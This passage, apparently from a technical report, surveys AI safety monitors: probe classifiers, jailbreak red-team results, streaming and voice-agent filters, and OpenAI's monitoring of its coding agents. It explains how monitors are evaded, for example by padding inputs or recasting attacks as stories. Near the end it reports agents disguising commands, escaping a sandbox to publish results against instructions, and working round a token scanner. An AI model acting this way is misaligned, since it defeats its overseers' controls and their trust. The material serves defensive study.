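In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker could get past the whole system by deceiving the weaker first stage, and that a probe might be especially exposed because it is part of the model under attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues instead that attackers find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its output. Tests on recorded attacks can't settle this disagreement, so the tests in which people attack the complete system matter more.

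### Four systems compared

The table compares the four designs. Only the refusal rates and the first and third columns of figures come directly from Cunningham and colleagues. The second column converts their relative overhead into a share of inference compute, assuming the old design added 23.7%.

| System | Overhead relative to old design | Approximate share of inference cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
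|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design (input and output classifiers) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 35.6% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check with two external classifiers | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old design's overhead, so the final system adds about 0.8% (0.035 × 23.7%) to the compute needed for inference. This figure is approximate because the "old design" in the 2026 comparison guarded a different model and used a smaller output classifier than the one behind the 23.7%. Anthropic estimates a similar overhead of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

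Nearly all of the remaining overhead comes from the second stage. In the previous design, the second stage processed 10% of traffic and accounted for 23% of an overhead of 27.8, or about 6.4. The final system escalates 5.5% of traffic, which would proportionally reduce the second stage's overhead to 3.5, the same as the reported total. To reduce the overhead further, Anthropic would have to escalate less traffic or use a smaller second classifier, since the probe adds almost none.

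The paper reports how much computing the checks use, but not how much delay they add. The probe should add almost none, but a second model has to read any exchange that is escalated, and an agent might have to wait for its verdict before running a tool.

### Why the refusal rates differ

Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% and the table's 0.073% measure different things, though both come from systems with separate input and output classifiers. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.073% is the share of production traffic that a later system refused in its first week of deployment.

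The researchers had also set the later system to refuse less. Its threshold allowed refusals on 0.1% of WildChat conversations, while the first version's allowed refusals to rise by up to 0.5% on WildChat conversations with several turns. The first version's rules covered only chemical weapons, and the later version's covered all four kinds.

Anthropic ran the final design in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, so the system checked real traffic without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared 99% of what it received. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

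Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the original rate was 0.38%. Compared with the old design in the table, the drop is about 32%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, so switching to the probe saved computing power but led to a few more refusals. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because the figure counts everything the system flagged.

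At a refusal rate of 0.05% per exchange, the earlier formula for false alarms gives a run of 100 exchanges about a 5% chance of a refusal, but the real risk depends heavily on the subject. An agent that fixes websites might never be refused, while one that helps a chemistry laboratory could be stopped far more often, particularly because the probe is more likely than the external classifiers to flag harmless science.

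### Small numbers of vulnerabilities

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four because it had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it obtains answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The rates in the table come from very few cases: 13 in 695,000 attempts for the old design, 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 for the two-stage check and 1 in 198,000 for the final system.

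If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage check, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the final test on average. They found one, and a result at least this good would occur about half the time by chance. The result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is worse than the old design's measured rate. The tests therefore give no real evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, though they are compatible with the more modest claim that the system now needs much less computation and is no easier to break.

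The evidence for reading the request and the reply together is somewhat better. All three later systems do this, and testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts across the three. If their true rate were the same as the old design's, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Under the same assumption, the exchange classifier's result alone would occur about a quarter of the time.

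Even these calculations are generous, because they treat each attempt as an independent trial. In the final test, participants made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, about one every 32 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with marking schemes, and paying more for attacks that worked on every question. The added guidance could have made vulnerabilities easier to find, while the new payments gave participants less reason to report partial successes.

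A universal jailbreak here means an attack that obtains at least half the normal detail on all eight questions. No participant found one against the final system. Testers had found four against the old design, but in a much longer campaign. Even if the final system were as easy to break this way as the old one, a test of its size would find none more than a third of the time. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks against the two-stage check without a probe, after substantial effort and with automated tools. Different testers can therefore get different results against the same system.

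### Use in later Claude models

Cunningham and colleagues state that the final design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has kept real-time classifiers on its later models, but these may not all use probes. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company has deployed blocking classifiers for chemical and biological harm with all its recent frontier models. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model has real-time classifier guards and the same protections against chemical and biological weapons as Claude Opus 4.8.

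There is some evidence that the design has spread to other kinds of harm. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards as a probe that screens all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. That would make the design more relevant to agents, which can carry out a cyberattack as well as explain one.

Wider rules also produce more false alarms. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives his rough impression that they fire on about 5% of a user's ordinary queries, which is a hundred times the rate in the Sonnet 4.5 trial. Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often, according to his *Claude Opus 5*. If his 5% is about right, that would be 0.75% of queries, and a run of 100 queries would still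 have about an even chance of at least one false alarm.

Anthropic reduced the harm from false alarms by having the older Opus 4.8 answer when Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are triggered. For an agent halfway through a long task, continuing with a less capable model is usually better than stopping, so the operator can set a stricter threshold than if every alarm ended the run.

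## Google's probes for Gemini: where the cheapest monitors miss

Anthropic compared its probes on exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens. An agent that reads a whole code repository may take in several hundred thousand tokens, and at that length some probes miss nearly every attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the same request.

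Monitors have trouble detecting requests for help with cyberattacks because they resemble legitimate ones. Someone repairing a website and someone attacking it may use much the same words to ask how a flaw can be exploited. The researchers had 3,175 training examples, nearly all of them short. Training on long inputs as well cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. So they looked for a probe that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

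### How a long input hides a short attack

A probe gives every token a score, but the operator needs one score for the whole input. The simplest method is to average:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 6 and each harmless token −2, and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. A request with 200 harmful tokens and 50 harmless ones scores (200 × 6 − 50 × 2) / 250 = 4.4, so the alarm goes off. If the attacker adds enough ordinary code to bring the input to 900,000 tokens, roughly the average length of Google's long test inputs, the score falls to −1.998, almost the same as the −2 the code would score without the attack.

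An attention probe also learns which tokens matter. It gives each token a relevance a_j and calculates a weighted average:

score = (sum of e^(a_j) × s_j) / (sum of e^(a_j))

If the probe gives harmful tokens a relevance of 5 and harmless ones 0, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. The harmful tokens then have 99.8% of the weight in the short request. In the long one, the 899,800 harmless tokens have 97% of the weight, so the score is about −1.7 and the probe raises no alarm, even though it rated the harmful tokens as more relevant.

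### Keeping the most suspicious passage

To fix this, the researchers stopped averaging over the whole input. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of learned weights, called heads. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds those scores together. The design they chose for further tests slides a ten-token window along the input, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. In the example, the best window scores 6 no matter how much code surrounds it.

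The disadvantage is that a long input offers more chances for harmless text to score highly. If one harmless window in a million crossed the threshold, an input of 250 tokens would have a 0.02% chance of a false alarm, while an input of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. (Neighbouring windows overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still grow with length.)

With either design, the probe can process each token as it arrives and keep only the recent window scores and the highest result so far, so the server does not need to store the activations for the whole input.

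### Errors on short, long and multi-turn inputs

The researchers built long attacks by placing a harmful request at the start or end of a collection of code repositories, or just before the last repository. Their multi-turn attacks are conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious over several messages. They set each probe's alarm threshold using only short inputs. The last row of the table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash as a language-model judge.

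| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn security talks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
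| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The window design reduces misses on long attacks from 88% to 3%, about as well as a probe trained on long inputs. The windowed probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks and Flash missed 14, which is weak evidence that the probe is better than Flash.

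The selected probe missed 68 of 259 multi-turn attacks, while Flash missed 35. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, which may be too few. The probe's ten-token window also covers only part of one message. The activations in that window reflect earlier text too, but the probe depends on Gemini having already connected the messages.

The probe that scores a conversation by its highest running average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. It follows an early Anthropic design. Google did not test Anthropic's later probe, which reads every layer and is trained with smoothed scores.

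Even the selected probe's 1.2% false-alarm rate on long inputs could be troublesome for an agent. An agent that read a different long input at each of 100 steps would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors were independent. In practice, an agent rereads mostly the same material at each step, so a passage that triggers the probe once may trigger it at every step until the passage leaves the context.

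Deliberate disguise caused the most misses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Pairing the probe with Gemini Flash

A language-model judge can correct some of the probe's mistakes. In Google's two-stage check, the probe clears inputs with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. The pair had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the lower error.

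The probe sends 8% of inputs to Flash according to the main text, and about 3% according to an appendix. If those inputs were of average length, the pair would cost about one-twelfth or one-thirty-third as much as Flash alone. The cost could be one-fiftieth if the probe mostly sends short inputs, since long ones account for most of the tokens. An operator whose difficult cases are long agent sessions might save much less.

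*StepShield*'s hybrid used the same arrangement and lost recall because its filter was often wrong even when its confidence was high. Google's probe evidently makes fewer of these mistakes, but if it gives a multi-turn attack a very low score, Flash never receives the conversation.

The researchers say their findings "directly informed" Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which probe design or threshold is in use, or what happens after an alarm, so the error rates in the table may not apply to the deployed system.

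### When averaging works better

Using the whole conversation sometimes works better than looking for its most suspicious passage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical or financial advice. Probes that used all the tokens did better than those that kept only the highest score or window. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Dilution was also less of a danger because no test input was longer than 4,000 tokens.

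OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples. The researchers then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations in which a model used tools, a fairly demanding test on unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o, though the researchers found substantial agreement between its labels and people's.

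The probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. It ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one 91.6% of the time. It did better than language models with 1 billion parameters and about as well as those with 8 to 12 billion, whether the researchers prompted them or fine-tuned them (trained them further for the task). Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself gave the best ranking, though the paper reports the score as 92.9% in one place and 97.0% in another.

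Rankings can hide a large difference at the low false-positive rates that operators need. When 1% of low-stakes conversations were flagged, the probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using the probe as a first stage that flags 20–40% of harmless traffic, but a second model would then have to read at least a fifth of all traffic.

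The paper bases its claim that probes use a million times less compute on formulas, not measurements. For the probe, the formulas count only its own arithmetic, about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters.

A probe alone can use a million times less compute than a language model, but a two-stage check saves far less because its second stage uses most of the compute. For example, when a probe sent 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the pair performed as well as that model did on all of them and used 2.5 times less compute.

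The researchers also found that individual words could mislead the probe. It rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". A question about how to harass people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, so harmless text can lower a harmful request's score even in a short input.

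### Probes made from logic gates

An operator monitoring for hundreds of kinds of harm needs hundreds of probes, and their memory use and delay add up. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) replace each probe's long list of weights with a few yes-or-no questions. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any token. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "an offer of something free".

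GateWatch records whether a feature was active at the last token, at any token, or at least twice. It combines these records with logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. For example, a spam detector might flag a message if it contains an offer AND does NOT end with a person's name. The operator can read the whole rule, which makes it easier to notice when a probe has learned an accidental pattern in its training data.

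The paper's opening example is recognising five-star Amazon reviews, a task unrelated to security. GateWatch was correct 95.49% of the time, compared with 89.44% for a probe that used all 16,384 features. Across 24 classification tasks, however, GateWatch averaged 80.49%, below both the full-feature probe (81.66%) and the best probe on raw activations (83.84%).

GateWatch could use every layer and token, while the other probes used one layer at the last token. When limited in the same way, it scored 74.02%. Its advantage is that it can search the whole model for a few useful features and then calculate only those.

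The average rule used 3.8 features and 3.5 gates and took up 26 kibibytes, about 1/4,400 as much as the full-feature probe. With 1,000 GateWatch probes running, the server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Under live traffic, the slowest 1% of decoding steps took 5.5% longer with GateWatch probes and 95.5% longer with full-feature probes. These tests included artificial probes and measured only the overhead of running them, so they don't show that 1,000 useful detectors would work together.

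The accuracy results also suggest that such small rules would miss harms that depend on how pieces of information relate to each other. On 13 tasks where the answer depends on what a text mentions, such as spam detection, GateWatch beat the full-feature probe by 2.6 percentage points on average. On 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, it was 5.6 points worse. A small rule could easily detect that an agent has opened a customer list and posted a message, but it might miss that the message contains the list, because detecting that requires comparing the two.

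### New inputs, new harms and harm across several actions

A probe can miss a harm because the harm takes an unfamiliar form, because the probe was never trained on it, or because it is visible only across several actions. Google's tests on long inputs and McKenzie and colleagues' tests on outside datasets examine unfamiliar forms of familiar harms. Better pooling helped with long inputs, and McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

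None of the three studies tested whether a probe for one harm detects another. Google's main tests cover only cyberattacks, and GateWatch builds a new rule for each task. The high-stakes study comes closest because its category includes many kinds of harm, but its training examples also covered a wide range of subjects.

Probes would be easier to add after someone discovers a new harm if they needed fewer examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results with very few harmful examples and many harmless ones. However, one of its tasks was spam detection, which is simple for a modern language model, and the researchers warn that success there doesn't guarantee that probes will detect new and complex misbehaviour by a model.

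Google's multi-turn test comes closest to testing for harm spread across several actions, but its conversations eventually become openly malicious. An agent can do harm through steps that each look routine, and whether those steps are acceptable may depend on a rule or permission. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) cites tests in which probes often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the situation. Google's researchers monitored only what users sent to Gemini and did not study whether a probe could raise an alarm while the model was working. Each tool-use conversation in the high-stakes study had a single label, so the results don't show whether a probe would have raised an alarm before the harmful tool call.

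## Spoken and streamed replies: checking while the output is already being delivered

In a phone call, an alarm raised after the reply is too late, because the caller has already heard it. There is also little time to check before the reply, because people in conversation typically start to answer about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops. To match that, a voice agent would have to detect that the caller has finished, work out a reply and start speaking within those 200 milliseconds. Llama Guard alone took 150 milliseconds per check in the test described earlier, and the fastest useful language-model judge in the March experiment took nearly 500.

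Waiting for a complete sentence takes even longer. If a model writes 200 characters a second (roughly 50 tokens), an 80-character sentence takes 0.4 seconds. A check that waits for the whole sentence therefore starts after a delay twice as long as the gap between speakers in human conversation. Text chat has a milder form of the same problem, since most chat services stream their replies word by word as the model writes them.

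### Buffered and asynchronous filters

Microsoft's Azure cloud service filters the replies of the OpenAI models it hosts. By default, it runs a blocking check, which holds back each chunk of text and releases it only if it passes. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes an asynchronous filter that customers can choose instead. This is a parallel check that runs while the text goes to the user token by token, so it adds no delay.

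With the asynchronous filter, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (some 170 words) of the offending text, and the stream then stops. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter result that stops the reply covers 991 characters that the service has already sent. Microsoft recommends that applications remove such text from the screen. It also warns that text flagged late as protected material may not qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

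Amazon's Bedrock service offers a similar choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode scans every chunk of a reply before the user receives it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem. AWS states no limit on how much text can reach the user before then. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, because masking has to happen before the text leaves the server.

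Both companies therefore default to the safer mode, but developers have a reason to switch. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a software toolkit, addresses complaints that replies from Azure arrive slowly and in big chunks. Some users reported solving this by selecting the asynchronous filter. A developer who does this to fix a jerky display also lets users receive text that the safer mode would have held back.

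A smaller buffer is a compromise between the two modes. Kong, which sells software that relays traffic between applications and AI models, lets operators set how many tokens to collect before sending them to Amazon's filter. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* explains that a small buffer allows quicker rejection but may need more calls to the filter. For example, a 300-token reply needs six calls with a 50-token buffer and 30 with a 10-token buffer. Very small chunks may also be harder to judge, because a dangerous instruction split between two chunks can look harmless in each. By default, Kong's software checks only the user's input, and operators have to change a setting for it to check replies.

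Even a buffered filter can let text through unchecked. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the Azure filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the application has to check the response for an error message. A separate library of checks from OpenAI also reports no violation by default when a check can't run. Operators who need to block all unchecked text have to change that default or, with Azure, withhold any reply that contains the error.

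### Checks at intervals during speech

OpenAI's kit for building agents checks a text agent's input in parallel by default, but for voice agents it supports only output checks, according to OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*. These checks read a transcript of the agent's speech. By default, they run every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*.

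These checks run in parallel, but they have more time than a text filter because a model usually writes a reply faster than a voice can speak it. The check can often stop the reply before the caller hears the harmful part, but the software must also discard the audio waiting to play. One of the kit's two connection types does this automatically when a reply is interrupted. With the other, a WebSocket connection, developers must stop the playback themselves, or the caller may hear words from a reply already cancelled.

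Developers can lengthen the interval between checks or check only at the end. If each check reads the transcript from the beginning, checking a 2,000-character reply every 100 characters means reading 21,000 characters in total, compared with 5,000 if the interval is 500. The longer interval saves most of the computation, but some problems will be caught later.

Checking what the caller says is harder because the agent works directly from the audio, while a separate model produces the transcript. OpenAI warns that this transcript may arrive after the reply has begun and is only a rough guide to what the agent understood. Developers can switch off automatic replies and check the transcript first, but then the caller waits for both the transcription and the check. Even then, a monitor could approve a sentence that the agent interpreted differently.

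### A second model that corrects the agent later

Some operators put their safety rules in the voice agent's own instructions. LiveKit, a company that makes software for voice agents, argues that complicated rules slow the agent down and make it worse at conversation. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* gives the rules to a second model instead.

The example is a support line for a ride-hailing company. A small, fast model, GPT-4.1 mini, talks to the caller. Each time the caller speaks, the larger GPT-4.1 reads the caller's last ten turns and looks for five kinds of problem, including physical danger, threats and attempted fraud. If it finds one, the software adds an instruction to the agent's context, such as an instruction to alert the safety team immediately. The agent receives this when it prepares its next reply.

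The caller never waits for the observer, so the observer can be slow. It runs one evaluation at a time, and anything the caller says during an evaluation is checked in the next one. If each evaluation takes two seconds, the verdict on a remark made just after one begins could take almost four seconds. If the agent has already started its next reply by then, the correction comes a turn later.

LiveKit's version monitors only the caller, on the view that the agent's replies don't need monitoring, so it would miss a harmful sentence that the agent spoke. A developer could have it monitor the agent too, but the correction would still arrive after the sentence. The correction is also only an instruction, which the agent might not follow. If the observer's evaluation fails, the software records the error and the call continues.

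The design suits problems that develop over a conversation. If a caller gradually reveals that they are in danger, getting the right response one turn late is much better than not getting it. The design doesn't suit cases where the harm is done as soon as the agent speaks.

### One harmful sentence under three arrangements

Suppose a bank's voice agent begins a 300-character reply with an 80-character sentence that reveals another customer's home address. The address starts after 50 characters. The model writes 200 characters a second, the voice speaks 15 a second, and each check takes half a second. Times are measured from when the model begins to write and exclude the time needed to turn text into sound.

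With either buffering or interval checks, the first check starts at 0.5 seconds, when the model has written 100 characters, and returns its verdict at 1.0 seconds. The observer in this example is a modified version that also reads the agent's replies.

| Arrangement | What the caller hears | What a reader would receive on a screen | Delay before a harmless reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffering in 100-character chunks | Nothing | Nothing | 1.0 second |
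| Parallel check every 100 characters | 15 characters, without the address | The whole sentence | None |
| Background observer | The whole sentence | The whole sentence | None |

Buffering delays each spoken reply only at the start. The second chunk passes its check at 1.5 seconds, before the voice finishes the first at 7.7 seconds, so the caller hears no further pauses. But a one-second silence before every reply would be five times the usual gap in human conversation.

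The interval check prevents the harm without any delay, but only because the agent is speaking. On a screen, the full sentence would appear after 0.4 seconds, and the application could remove it at 1.0 seconds. Few people would read an address in those 0.6 seconds, but a program that saves the stream would still have it.

In general, a parallel check stops the harmful words before the caller hears them if

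K/g + c < h/s.

Here K is the number of characters the model has written when the check starts, g is its writing speed, c is how long the check takes, h is the number of characters before the harmful words, and s is the speaking speed. In the example, the left side is 1.0 seconds and the right side is 3.3 seconds. A judge that took 3.3 seconds, as AgentBouncer's arbiter did, would finish at 3.8 seconds, so the caller would hear the start of the address.

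If 300 characters of harmless speech came before the same sentence, the voice would reach the address after 23 seconds, well after the slow judge finished at 5.3 seconds. The danger is therefore greatest at the start of a reply. An operator could buffer only the opening and check the rest in parallel. It could also start each reply with a fixed phrase such as "Let me check that for you", which takes about 1.7 seconds to say and would give even the slow judge enough time.

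These results depend on the assumed speeds. If the model wrote only slightly faster than the voice spoke, most of the head start would disappear.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can check it before the user receives a reply. *Beyond Content Safety*, published in March 2026, describes a monitor that checks the reasoning as the model writes it. After each step, marked by a blank line, a second language model reads the question and all the steps so far. It looks for nine kinds of fault, including miscalculation and reasoning in circles, and interrupts the first model if it finds one.

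*Beyond Content Safety* reports good results against attacks that steer the reasoning towards a wrong answer. In one such attack, BadChain, the attacker puts misleading worked examples in the prompt. Without the monitor, BadChain succeeded 78% of the time against one model and 73% against another. It never succeeded with the monitor running. Planting a wrong answer in the prompt worked 30% and 36% of the time without the monitor, and 3% and 5% with it.

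Under BadChain, the total time with the monitor was 1.04 times the time without it. Under the planted-answer attack it was 0.66 times, because the monitor stopped the model early and saved the time it would have spent writing the rest. The saving was far larger for an attack that traps a model in endless reasoning, where the time fell from over 428 seconds to less than four. (The paper first defines its ratio as a comparison between attacked and normal runs, but the figures fit a comparison with and without the monitor.)

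As noted earlier, the researchers timed only runs under attack, and the overhead on ordinary runs could be much higher. If the monitor stops a run after a fraction f of its normal length, and monitoring makes each part of the run take longer by a share o, then

time with monitor ÷ time without = f × (1 + o).

A ratio of 0.66 could mean that the monitor stopped runs after 60% of their length and added 10% to the time (0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66), or that it stopped them after a third and doubled the time. An ordinary run continues to the end, so the ratio would be 1.1 in the first case and 2.0 in the second. The 1.04 is ambiguous for the same reason. The monitor defeated every BadChain attack, presumably by stopping most of them early. If the attacked runs averaged 80% of the usual length, the monitor would add 30% to the time of an ordinary run.

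The true overhead may be much smaller. The researchers argue that the monitor adds only about one step of delay, because it checks each step while the model writes the next. This holds only if the monitor checks steps as fast as the model writes them. Suppose the model writes a step every second and the monitor takes two seconds to check each one, one at a time. A 20-step answer would be ready after 20 seconds, but the last check would finish after 41. The operator would have to delay the answer by 21 seconds or release it before the checks had finished. Researchers would need to time responses to ordinary questions with and without the monitor to measure the actual overhead.

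In a test on ordinary reasoning, the monitor wrongly flagged two of 193 correct runs (1.04%). With so few errors, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.7%. This test used Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, while the attack tests used GPT-4o, so the false-alarm rate may not apply to the monitor that stopped the attacks.

The blank-line rule also failed in one of the paper's examples. A model got stuck in a loop without producing a blank line, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step and ran out of space trying to quote it in its verdict. The run took 50 seconds instead of 42. A check at fixed intervals, like the one in OpenAI's voice kit, would have started after the first hundred characters whatever the model wrote.

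### Words can be corrected, but a payment may not be

An operator who interrupts a model's reasoning loses little, because nothing has happened yet. The operator can delete text from a screen, though someone may have copied it. The agent can't take back speech, but it can correct a wrong statement in its next sentence. A correction doesn't undo a money transfer or recover a customer's file that the agent has sent to a stranger.

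A caller to LiveKit's support line might invent a complaint to get a refund. If the agent can issue refunds, it may issue one in the same turn, while the observer's fraud warning arrives only for the next turn. The interval checks in OpenAI's kit could also miss the refund, because they run on the transcript of the agent's speech, and a tool call may not appear there.

A voice agent can therefore use parallel checks for what it says and a blocking check for any tool call that is hard to reverse. In one of OpenAI's examples, the voice agent sends a refund request and the conversation so far to a server, where a different and possibly slower model evaluates the request before the agent gets an answer.

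The caller has to wait for that evaluation, but a pause in the middle of a task is easier to explain than a silence before every reply. OpenAI suggests having the agent announce that it is about to use a tool, or say something else to fill the time. The agent can't handle new requests until the tool finishes, so this works for a check that takes a few seconds. If a person has to approve the refund, the agent may have to tell the caller to expect an answer later and end the call.

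Developers also need to confirm that the blocking check covers the tool they are using. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the kit's tool checks apply to functions that developers define. The checks don't cover the kit's built-in tools for running commands, operating a computer and editing files, or tools that OpenAI hosts. A developer who gives an agent one of these tools needs a separate control, such as human approval or a restricted environment.

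## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: review after the action

OpenAI allows half an hour to check the coding agents its employees use, because the check reviews work the agents have already done. The operator of a voice agent, by comparison, has about a second to check a reply. In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Four months later, agents running on OpenAI models without such a monitor broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

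### A strong monitor with time to read

The March system used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, as a language-model judge. The judge received the whole session, including what the agent had read, its tool calls, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. In March the agents acted without waiting for a verdict, though OpenAI said it aimed to check actions before they ran, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

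A judge like this takes a lot of time and computation to run as a blocking check. If it read the full record before each of 100 equally long steps, it would read about 50 times as much text as in a single review of the finished session. Storing its earlier work on the server would avoid much of that rereading, but it would still need time to reason about each step. After the session, the operator can reasonably use the largest model and the complete record. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each session, including older models, so that what one model misses matters less.

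The agent's reasoning is probably the most valuable part of the record. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. OpenAI keeps the reasoning because it often shows what the agent is trying to do, whereas Anthropic withholds the agent's own text from auto mode's classifier.

The monitor flagged agents that disguised commands to get past a monitor, called other copies of themselves to get round a restriction, tried to upload files to the public internet, or tried to plant instructions in text meant for the user. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to the agents being too eager to finish their tasks. It found no sabotage, scheming towards hidden goals, or deliberate underperformance.

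That is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised such behaviour. It flagged everything that employees had reported independently, along with further cases. But this comparison doesn't give a miss rate, because it leaves out any misconduct that both the employees and the monitor failed to recognise.

### What half an hour can and cannot undo

Half an hour is usually soon enough to restore a deleted file or reverse a change to shared code. It is too late to protect private data that someone has already copied. It may also be too late for a leaked password, because cancelling the password does little once an intruder has used it to create other accounts.

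Publication can become irreversible just as quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model left its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it.

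However, the model had spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox before it posted anything. A monitor could have stopped the upload if it had read the session as it ran, rather than after it ended, and alerted someone within 30 minutes. When harm takes long preparation, an alert within half an hour of the first suspicious step may be fast enough.

### A monitor that can pause a long session

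OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model after incidents like this one. In another, a scanner blocked a command from the model because it contained an access token. The model then got past the scanner in several steps and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent and can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether to continue.

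OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company gives no counts, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions in the replay. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating may be partly due to luck.

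Leaving the decision to the user brings back the risk of approval fatigue, particularly if the user wants the job finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but does not report a false-alarm rate.

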